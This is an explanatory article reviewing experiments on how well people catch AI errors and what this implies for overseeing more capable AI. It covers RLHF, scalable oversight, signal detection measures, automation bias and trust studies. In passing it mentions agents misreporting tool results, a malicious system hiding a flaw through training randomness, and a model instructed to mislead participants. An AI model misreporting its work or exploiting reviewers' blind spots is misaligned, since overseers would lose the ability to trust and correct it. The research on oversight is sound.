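# What studies of people catching AI errors imply for overseeing more capable AI

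## How people check AI output, and how their success is measured

Human oversight of AI means that people decide whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable and act on that judgment. The output may be an answer, a summary, a piece of code or a proposed action. Companies use these judgments to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and to decide whether a new model is fit for release. Doctors, programmers and officials make them daily when they accept or overrule a system's proposals. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe also rely on these judgments, so they depend on how often people notice a system's mistakes. Psychologists and AI researchers have measured this in experiments, nearly all with systems whose mistakes someone could still recognise.

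### Where human verdicts enter

People's verdicts on AI output have the widest effect during training, when one labeler's choice can shape answers to millions of users. Training usually incorporates these verdicts through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) justifies this method on the grounds that people often know what they want from a system only implicitly and cannot write it down as a formula. It proposes learning the formula from people's reactions and then training the system to score well on it.

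Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They show labelers a prompt with two answers and record which one each labeler prefers. To these choices they fit a second model, the reward model, which is usually a copy of the first with a small extra part that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score, r. The scores have to predict the choices through this equation:

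P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that labelers will prefer A 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

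Nothing in the recipe requires the preferred answer to be true. Lambert points out that it only has to beat the alternative shown, and sometimes all the answers shown are wrong. If labelers prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one 70% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer about 0.85 points higher, and training favors it.

Developers now use other training methods alongside RLHF. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, they can reward correct results directly. They also replace some human ratings with ratings by other AI models, though according to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows what proportion. Human judgment matters most for work that no program can grade.

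People also judge models before release. In much of this testing, they see two answers side by side, often from an old and a new version of a model, and vote for one, just as labelers do when producing training data. The public site Arena runs such comparisons between anonymous models. These votes don't change a model directly, but they help developers decide which model to release.

Once an AI system is in use, its users become its reviewers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight at this stage as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when necessary. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-written report on one patient. They distinguish this real-time work from slower, systemic oversight, in which developers review results in bulk and retrain a system that has drifted. Article 14 of the European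 Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that simply adding a person is unlikely to stop a system from producing harmful decisions. Gaube and colleagues add that badly arranged oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Deciding whether to approve an AI's work during use has also become harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this happened. Older systems made predictions that someone could compare with an outcome. Language models write long texts and programs that often have no single right answer. Agents string together many steps, and their actions and intermediate results arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. An agent can also misreport what its tools returned, in a way that looks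 plausible and takes work to disprove.

### When the system is abler than its reviewers

All of this assumes that the reviewer can tell good work from bad. When a system is better at the task than its reviewers, that assumption is in doubt at every stage. In training, the model learns to produce the mistakes that labelers miss. In testing, a flawed model passes. In use, the error ends up in the patient's file or the company's software. Successive checks give little protection against a systematic error, meaning one that reviewers make in the same direction on the same kind of case. If people in general cannot see a certain kind of flaw, labelers, testers and users will all miss it, even if there are more of them.

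Researchers call the problem scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the supervision of systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". The meaning has shifted a little from an older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets beside this one. That definition, from 2016, concerned making good use of limited human attention. Lack of time is a different problem from lack of ability, since a hurried expert can catch an error by taking another hour, while a novice may not catch it in a month. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states the harder version, in which oversight must stay reliable even though the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

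The same name also covers the proposed remedies, most of which use AI to help the weaker judge. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer to call these remedies "amplified oversight". They are still mostly confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a procedure in production.

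If nobody can tell that an answer is wrong, nobody can score the people reviewing it. Sandwiching, a design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using weaker reviewers instead of waiting for stronger models. Experimenters pick a task at which the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people, who act as reviewers, and that of experts, who can score the results. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training, and no access to a clinician or the medical literature, could get a language model to give only sound medical advice.

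Bowman and colleagues describe a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model, using the oversight method being tested, until they are convinced that it performs the task well. The experts can't help them during this loop, but afterwards judge whether they were right to be convinced. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and repeat the process. They aim for a method reliable enough that the inner loop succeeds the first time, because no experts would be able to judge the results of a truly superhuman system.

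Most studies simplify this design. Bowman and colleagues let people converse with a model but not retrain it, and used multiple-choice questions so that an answer key could replace the experts. In that first trial, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did without it. Later studies apply the design to more practical work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies non-experts who describe the software they want in plain language and leave a model to build it. It measures success by how close they come to what expert supervision would achieve. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, describes a version in which the human raters are worse at fact-checking than their AI assistant, which is worse than professional fact-checkers.

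### Counting what reviewers catch

Take the simplest case, a reviewer who can only approve or reject. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The wrong outputs that get through make up the false acceptance rate, which is one minus the catch rate. Reviewers also err in the other direction, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. (Terms vary between papers, since a "false positive" may be a good answer rejected or a bad one approved, depending on what the study set out to detect.)

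None of these rates is quite what the person relying on an approved output wants to know, which is how likely it is to be wrong. This is the residual error. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, m the share of those errors that reviewers miss, and f the false alarm rate. Then

P(wrong | approved) = e·m / (e·m + (1−e)(1−f))

Residual error is the share of approved outputs that are wrong. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20% are wrong, and its reviewers miss 40% of the wrong outputs and reject 10% of the correct ones. They approve 80 wrong outputs and 720 correct ones, so the residual error is 80 out of 800, or 10%. Review has halved the error rate, but the reviewers have also rejected 80 correct outputs.

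With the same reviewers, residual error rises to 31% if half of the system's outputs are wrong and falls to 2.3% if only 5% are. A low residual error could therefore be due to either good reviewers or a good system. Residual error also covers only a single approval. An agent that completes ten approved steps, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, has only about a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

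Researchers know e in an experiment because they planted the errors or hold the answer key, but nobody knows it in real use. A company can count how many outputs its staff approved, but to learn how many of those were wrong it needs a better check than the one its staff used. For work beyond any expert's ability, such a check may not exist. Estimates of m and f therefore have to come from experiments.

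### Sensitivity and suspicion

A reviewer's catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models as reviewers. Each had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, but one of them also rejected 58% of the good ones. Its false alarm rate rose to 96% when each recommendation came with a longer account of how carefully the assistant had checked its work.

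Signal detection theory combines the two. Psychologists and statisticians developed its modern form in the early 1950s. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study people who watch for errors in AI systems. In this theory, every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the ranges overlap, so some correct answers seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects any output more suspicious than that.

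Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart right and wrong outputs look to that person:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The reviewers in the worked example, with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, have a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53. Somebody guessing has a d′ of zero. The other number is the criterion, which expresses how much suspicion the reviewer needs before rejecting:

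c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

When c is zero, the cut-off lies midway between the two kinds of output. A positive value means the reviewer needs stronger grounds to reject an output, and a negative value means weaker grounds are enough. For the same reviewers, c is 0.51, so they lean towards approval. The standard form of the theory assumes bell curves of equal width, but real data do not always fit that assumption.

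Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two numbers together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the theory gives the example of two people taking a memory test. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones, while the other scores 98% and 50%. Their accuracies are 84% and 74%, but both have a d′ of 2, which means they can tell old from new equally well and the second is readier to say "old".

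The reverse case, where accuracy holds steady while the catch rate falls sharply, is more worrying for oversight. The numbers in this table are invented, and the first row repeats the worked example.

| | Outputs wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Residual error | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 20% | 60% | 10% | 84% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| More lenient reviewers | 20% | 24% | 1% | 84% | 16% | 1.62 | 1.52 |
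| Better system, subtler errors | 5% | 10% | 10% | 86% | 5% | 0 | 1.28 |

In the second row, the reviewers now reject an output only when they are nearly certain it is wrong. They catch 48 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 120, but they also reject 8 good outputs instead of 80, so the total number of wrong decisions stays the same. They can still tell errors from good outputs as well as before, but they are less willing to reject. Clearer instructions or a higher penalty for misses might restore that willingness.

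No such instruction would help in the third row, where the system has improved and reviewers cannot see the errors it still makes. They reject the same share of wrong outputs as of right ones, so their verdicts do not help identify errors, and the error rate is 5% both before review and among approved outputs. Accuracy has still risen by two points and residual error has halved, entirely because the system improved. Anyone watching only those two figures would conclude that oversight was going well.

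An experiment with real people found a pattern similar to the second row. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 participants look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who saw the AI's recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone. The criterion for people who got tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, did not differ reliably from that of people working alone. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but this knowledge had no effect on the criterion. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to tasks like code review. Still, the experiment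 shows that comparing only accuracy can miss a change in the kind of mistakes people make.

A lenient criterion is not always a fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for the best one. A reviewer should reject when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by at least

β* = (P(right) / P(wrong)) × (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)

where V_CR and V_H are the values of a correct approval and of a caught error, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and of a miss. If the stakes are equal on both sides, the second fraction is 1 and only the error rate counts. With 20% of outputs wrong the threshold is 4 to 1, and with 5% wrong it is 19 to 1. For a reviewer with a constant d′ of 1.5 this means catching 43% of errors in the first case and just 11% in the second. Such a reviewer is no less skilled or careful than before, and is making the fewest mistakes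 possible. If a miss matters ten times as much as a false alarm, though, the best catch rate at 5% wrong rises to 63%. Whether a low catch rate counts as a failure thus depends partly on what the missed errors cost, which few laboratory tasks imitate well.

Many of the experiments contain only a handful of wrong outputs, and a reviewer who catches all of them, or none, has an infinite z. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding half a case to each count, which makes d′ usable but still rough. Side-by-side comparisons like those used in RLHF avoid the problem of the criterion because the rater only picks the better of two answers, and percent correct is a fair measure there, according to OECS. When an AI assistant advises the reviewer, the results need to be split by whether the assistant was right, because an average conceals over-reliance. As Bridgers explains, help can raise accuracy overall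 while making people do worse than they would have alone when the assistant is wrong.

### Two expectations

One long-standing expectation is that people will still be able to check AI systems more capable than themselves, because checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued this at length in a December 2022 post, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He noted that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. His most telling example is scientific review. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. If checking is also easier for AI output in general, reviewers have a lasting advantage, which AI help can extend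 to increasingly hard tasks.

Leike also listed exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than verifying it. Code is much harder to check if the reviewer may not run it, and work designed to deceive may be harder still. A malicious system could plant a flaw through the random numbers used in training, where a reviewer unaware of the trick would never look. The formal version of the argument comes from computer science, where most researchers believe that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. But those problems belong to a class defined by having easily checked solutions, and whether a legal opinion, a safety plan or a year of AI-run research resembles them is in dispute. The agreement between committees is also open to doubt, since reviewers who share a blind spot will agree too.

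The opposing expectation is that stronger systems will make errors people cannot see. As a system improves, its crude mistakes disappear first, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes look right. Training on human approval could add to this by rewarding mistakes that labelers miss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that people are also more likely to defer to a system when they should not if they believe it knows more than they do. Bridgers pictures the result as two crossing curves, with models' ability rising past people's ability to supervise them.

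The two expectations can both be true, because the first compares the effort of checking with the effort of producing, while the second concerns the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reading a proof can remain far quicker than finding one even as readers miss more of the flaws. Everyone expects e to fall as systems improve. The dispute is over whether m will rise slowly enough, or respond well enough to AI assistance, for human verdicts to remain informative. What do experiments on people catching the mistakes of today's models predict about m when the model is more capable than the person judging it, and can a plan for safe AI rely on that prediction?

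## How many errors people find when they check without AI help

### Peer reviewers

The miss rate m is easiest to estimate for human work, where reviewers are roughly as able as the authors they check. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

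Haste doesn't seem to explain this. Reviewers in the trial spent nearly two hours on a manuscript, according to figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Training had only small effects on what reviewers found, whether they attended a workshop or worked through a self-taught package. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

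These figures are measured per error, not per output as a catch rate is, and a reviewer needs to find only one serious error to reject a paper. If every reviewer had an independent 29% chance of spotting each of the nine errors, 95% of reviewers would find at least one. Scores on the first paper varied more than that model allows (a standard deviation of 1.9, against 1.4 at most), so some reviewers were much better than others and more than 5% probably found nothing. A paper with nine major errors is also unusually easy to catch. If it had only one, of average difficulty, about seven in ten reviewers would miss it.

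Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary paper contains, but the overlap between reviewers gives a rough idea of the share they catch. If two people search independently and all flaws are equally easy to spot, the second person's catch rate is the share of the first person's finds that the second also finds. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) examined the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and found that one human reviewer raised 25.8% of another's criticisms. That is close to the BMJ result, but the match is weak evidence because criticisms include suggestions as well as errors, reviewers may have different specialties, and another measure of overlap in the same study was only 3.1%. Reviewers also flag many things that aren't serious errors. Expert scientists judged just 48.2% of the criticisms from each paper's top-rated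 human reviewer to be correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

Kim and colleagues also cast doubt on Leike's example of the NeurIPS committees, which agreed on 77% of papers. In both 2014 and 2021, each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Overall agreement looks high because both committees reject most papers. If they disagree on 23% of papers and each rejects half of what the other accepts, each must accept about 23%. Two committees accepting that many at random would agree 65% of the time. The real committees agreed more often, but not by enough to show that checking research is easy.

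### Doctors, programmers and scientists checking AI

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 children in an emergency department to receive discharge documents either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by a language model. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts in the final analysis. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). With so few cases, either rate could be off by 15 or 20 percentage points, though the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential.

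In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also measured false alarms. They built five datasets of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with expert annotations showing which solutions are flawed and, in most cases, where the errors are. For several datasets, they measured how well an individual expert could tell flawed solutions from sound ones.

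Programmers judged solutions to competition problems. Half were correct programs written by people, and half contained a subtle bug that GPT-4 had introduced. The programmers rejected 98% of the buggy programs and only 1% of the correct ones. Clinicians who judged GPT-4's long answers to difficult medical exam questions rejected 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the sound ones. The clinicians' d′ was about 1.3, compared with more than 4 for the programmers. Their criterion was about 0.8, which means they leaned towards approval.

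Checking is more spread out when the reviewer supervises a project instead of reading one document. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist who directed a team of AI agents through three experiments at an X-ray facility. A lead agent coordinated four others, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and plotted the results. Afterwards, other AI models went through the transcripts to identify each correction, who had made the error and who had noticed it first.

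The scientist was the first to notice 3 of the subordinate agents' 24 errors (12%) in the first experiment, 8 of 64 (12%) in the second and 15 of 57 (26%) in the third. For the lead agent's errors, the shares were 23%, 5% and 17%. These aren't true catch rates, because the totals leave out errors that nobody noticed, which inflates the shares. The shares also don't count errors that the scientist would have noticed if an agent hadn't noticed them first. Some of the errors were only typos or tentative estimates.

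| Work checked | Reviewers | Time | Errors | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 607 journal reviewers | Nearly 2 hours each | Planted | 29–33% of major errors | Not reported |
| Short programs | Programmers | Not reported | Planted | 98% | 1% |
| AI answers to medical exam questions | Clinicians | Not reported | Natural | 44% | 8% |
| AI discharge summaries | Emergency clinicians | Not reported | Natural | 82% of unsupported additions, 27% of wrong expansions | Not reported |
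| AI-run X-ray experiments | One scientist | Over 50 hours in total | Natural | 12–26% of subordinate agents' known errors | Not reported |

### What makes an error easy to miss

The difference between the programmers and the clinicians probably has less to do with skill than with the means of checking. A program's output can be tested, and Recchia and colleagues asked the programmers to supply a test case that each rejected program failed, or four that each approved program passed. A clinician reading an argument for a diagnosis has no such test. Medical expertise and extra time were often not enough to settle the medical questions. The clinicians who annotated the medical answers, a separate group from those in the table, could look things up online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but each chose the official answer from five options only 51–59% of the time.

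A reviewer who can check an AI's reasoning but not test it can miss a bad argument for a correct conclusion. In one part of *FindTheFlaws*, programmers read GPT-4's explanations of why a program was right or wrong. In about half the cases where GPT-4 had reached the correct verdict, at least one of two programmers found something wrong with its explanation. Usually only one of the two noticed a flaw, and their descriptions of it matched 26% of the time. Matches were more common, at 60% across the wider set, when the explanation supported the wrong verdict or was otherwise unsound. A reviewer who approves an AI's work because its conclusion is right may be approving reasoning that would fail on another case.

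Readers can catch some errors only by comparing the output with something else. In the discharge summaries, this comparison isn't always hard. An unsupported addition looks fine on the page, but a clinician who knows the case may notice that the added event never happened. The same clinician may more easily miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because it corresponds to something in the notes.

The X-ray scientist was best placed to notice errors that showed up in plots. In the third experiment, the lead agent had confirmed that the instrument could take steps as small as 0.01 mm. The scientist saw from a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent then fixed the program. Luthra and colleagues found that agents more often diagnosed problems from code and logs, which the scientist could hardly have read in full. The agents sent nearly 4,000 messages over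 the three sessions. In the second experiment, the scientist noticed only 5% of the lead agent's errors. Many of the lead agent's errors in that experiment were misstatements about the subordinate agents' own programs, and the subordinates corrected them.

Missing information is even harder to spot, because nothing on the page draws attention to it. According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly difficult to spot.

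Omissions are also common. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries, 10% contained inaccurate statements, 42% contained invented ones, and 47% left out clinically relevant information. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may omit less. But if omissions are frequent and hard to see, a catch rate that counts only false statements will overstate how well review works.

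Reviewers' expectations also matter, though a stated error rate seems to help some reviewers and not others. Partway through the medical annotation, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. The one clinician who had answered every question then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the official answer 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians, who had divided the questions among themselves, hardly changed. The warning wasn't randomised, so the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones.

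### Planted and natural errors

When experimenters plant the errors, they know exactly how many there are and can mix in sound work to measure false alarms. But planted errors are ones somebody thought of, and they may be easier or harder to see than those a system makes on its own. *FindTheFlaws* includes errors deliberately selected or written to be difficult to find. For the programming set, the researchers kept only the bugs that GPT-4 failed to recognise when asked to check the code, yet programmers still caught nearly all of them. For a set of graduate-level science questions, they asked experts to write flawed solutions that would fool a non-expert even with internet access and a calculator. Neither set shows how often a model makes such errors unprompted.

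Errors also tend to be far more common in studies that plant them than in ordinary work. A reviewer has more reason to keep looking when half the programs are flawed than when nearly all of them are sound.

Natural errors avoid these problems because the system actually made them. But experts have to find them first, and any they miss are marked correct in the answer key. Suppose 100 answers are wrong, experts recognise 60 of them, and reviewers reject 40, all among those 60. The measured catch rate is 67%, but the true rate is 40%. Experts are likely to miss more errors on harder tasks, so this bias probably grows as the true catch rate falls.

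Experts also disagree, and researchers usually drop the disputed cases. In the medical exam set, Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of 319 questions because neither annotating clinician had chosen the official answer. In another set, experts in law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar, marked AI-written arguments sentence by sentence, and the researchers left out the 18% of sentences on which the experts differed. New experts then caught between 82% and 90% of the flawed sentences among the rest, with false alarm rates of 1% to 9%. These are good results for sentences clear enough for experts to agree on, but a reviewer of a more capable system would face cases closer to the disputed ones.

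Rejecting a flawed answer is also easier than identifying the flaw. On 125 of the flawed medical answers, clinicians' explanations of the problem matched the annotators' only 34% of the time, as judged by an AI model. Some of the mismatches may only reflect different wording. But a reviewer who rejects a flawed answer for the wrong reason is right by luck, and may not be as lucky on another kind of task.

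### From the baseline to harder tasks

In these experiments, people caught anywhere from about a quarter of the errors to nearly all of them. The rate depended more on whether the reviewer had a good test than on whether a person or a machine did the work, so none of the experiments gives a general human catch rate that would apply to stronger systems. Code with reliable tests might remain easy to check for a long time, even when a more capable system writes it, while medical advice from a weaker system might already be too hard to check.

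The medical exam set comes close to a situation people worry about with advanced AI, because some models already judge these answers more accurately than the clinicians did. o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, rejected 78% of the flawed answers and none of the sound ones. Researchers could measure this accuracy only because the questions came with official answers, which at least one of two other clinicians had independently chosen.

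Catch rates for each kind of error are more useful than an overall rate, because they show what happens when the mix of errors changes. In the discharge trial, clinicians caught 24 of the 44 unsupported additions and wrongly expanded abbreviations, or 55%, and left 20 in place. Suppose a better model made no unsupported additions but wrongly expanded just as many abbreviations. It would make half as many errors, but clinicians who checked just as carefully would catch only 27% of them and leave 16. Halving the errors in the drafts would remove only a fifth of those in the signed documents. Clinicians might also check less carefully, with fewer obvious mistakes to keep them alert.

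## What happens to checking when the system is usually right

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a system's errors because the system makes fewer of them, even if each error is as easy to see as before. People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, and they check a source less closely once they trust it. Either effect would make the miss rate m rise as the error rate e falls.

### Rare errors

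Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and that drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare. Real targets can be even rarer than 1%, as in North American breast screening, where there are three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

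Signal detection theory offers one explanation. When nearly every output is fine, reviewers come to need more suspicion before they reject one. Take the reviewers in the earlier worked example, who caught 60% of errors with a false alarm rate of 10%, which is a d′ of about 1.5. Suppose they grow more reluctant to reject, and their false alarm rate falls to 2%. Then

z(catch rate) = d′ + z(2%) = 1.53 − 2.05 = −0.52

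which corresponds to a catch rate of 30%. Their d′ hasn't changed, but they catch half as many errors. If the system's error rate has meanwhile fallen from 20% to 5%, the number of wrong outputs they approve per 1,000 drops from 80 to 35. Had they kept their old criterion, it would have dropped to 20.

The same shift lowers the catch rate far less when errors are easy to recognise. The programmers in the last section, who could test the code, caught 98% of bugs with 1% false alarms. If their false alarm rate also fell to a fifth, they would still catch 93%. The clinicians who judged medical answers would go from catching 44% of errors to catching 19%.

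Researchers disagree about how much of the rarity effect is a shift in criterion. For searches of moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses to how much evidence people need before they respond, rather than to giving up too soon. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials, and blames lapses of attention instead. A higher penalty for misses might make an attentive reviewer readier to reject an output, but a change in criterion doesn't help if the reviewer hasn't really read it.

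The size of the effect may not carry over to AI output, because people searching luggage know roughly what a weapon looks like, while someone reading a legal memo may not know what form an error would take. To the extent that the effect does carry over, catch rates measured where errors are common will overstate how often people catch a very reliable system's errors.

### Trust and the track record

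Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to give too little weight to evidence against it. In a 2022 experiment with professional recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that this bias grew with the quality of the AI. Recruiters with a better AI put less effort into each application and judged applicants less accurately than those with a worse one.

This would be less of a problem if people adjusted their trust to a system's record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether they do. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of these questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue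 for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Final question | Participants saw the right answers? | Switched after 4 of 4 right | Switched after 2 of 4 right | Switched after 0 of 4 right |
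|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (203 of 420 students) | One they were confidently right about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (same group) | One they were confidently right about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults) | One they were confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

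In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and those with the worst advisor became warier. In the second, participants got no feedback, and an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Because the researchers had run these experiments at different times, in the third they randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. To make persuasion harder, they also had the advisor argue for the wrong answer on the final question, which was the one the participant had been most confidently right about, so every switch was a false acceptance. With feedback, people again trusted the better advisor more, switching 67% of the time for the one that had always been right and 21% for the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily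 be chance.

The third experiment also shows a drawback of feedback that matters more when the system is reliable. Among people whose advisor had been right four times, 67% of those who had seen the results gave up a correct answer when the advisor was then wrong, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Each group had about 50 people, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback protected people from a bad advisor, but it also seems to have made them more likely to follow a good advisor the one time it was wrong.

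Participants trusted the AI before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisors, participants who disagreed with the advisor in their first conversation switched to the advisor's answer 83% of the time when it was the AI and 50% when it was a person. They weren't told which they were talking to, though 94% of those with the AI later guessed correctly. A record of four right answers made the AI more persuasive but made no clear difference for the human advisors. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls only when people get evidence of errors.

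In the third experiment, participants apparently recognised some of the advisor's false claims but drew no conclusion about the advisor itself. When it disagreed with them during the first four conversations and they got no feedback, they accepted 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones, and many trusted it again on the final question. Across the pooled experiments, the estimated advantage of true claims over false ones was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident in their own answer, but about one point for people who were 50% confident. People therefore resisted false claims best when they knew enough to need the least help. Even confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

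People may also misread the reasons for an AI's errors. In the first experiment, the worst advisor had been instructed to mislead participants. They rated it as frequently wrong, but thought it was about as likely to be mistaken as to be following such instructions.

These experiments probably don't show how often people would defer in ordinary use. The participants had no financial reason to be right, the conversations were short, and the advisor argued for answers it may not have chosen. A conversation also persuaded people far more often than a one-line hint naming the answer (42% against 17% in the third experiment), so some of the persuasion came from the arguments. But the effect of feedback doesn't depend on this, because it also appeared with one-line hints. Among people who had seen the results, 25% switched their answer after a hint from an advisor with a good record and 6% after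 a hint from one with a bad record. Among those who hadn't, the figures were 19% and 16%.

### Research that confirms the answer

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* gave people much more chance to check an AI's answers than a five-minute conversation does. Its 106 participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban over several weeks. On each question, they gave a probability for each option before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of researching the question online without AI. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, but the researchers had told participants only that it was right most of the time.

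After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. They shifted less towards its answer overall in those cases, so they did pick up some signs of error. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The list made no significant difference overall, and their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

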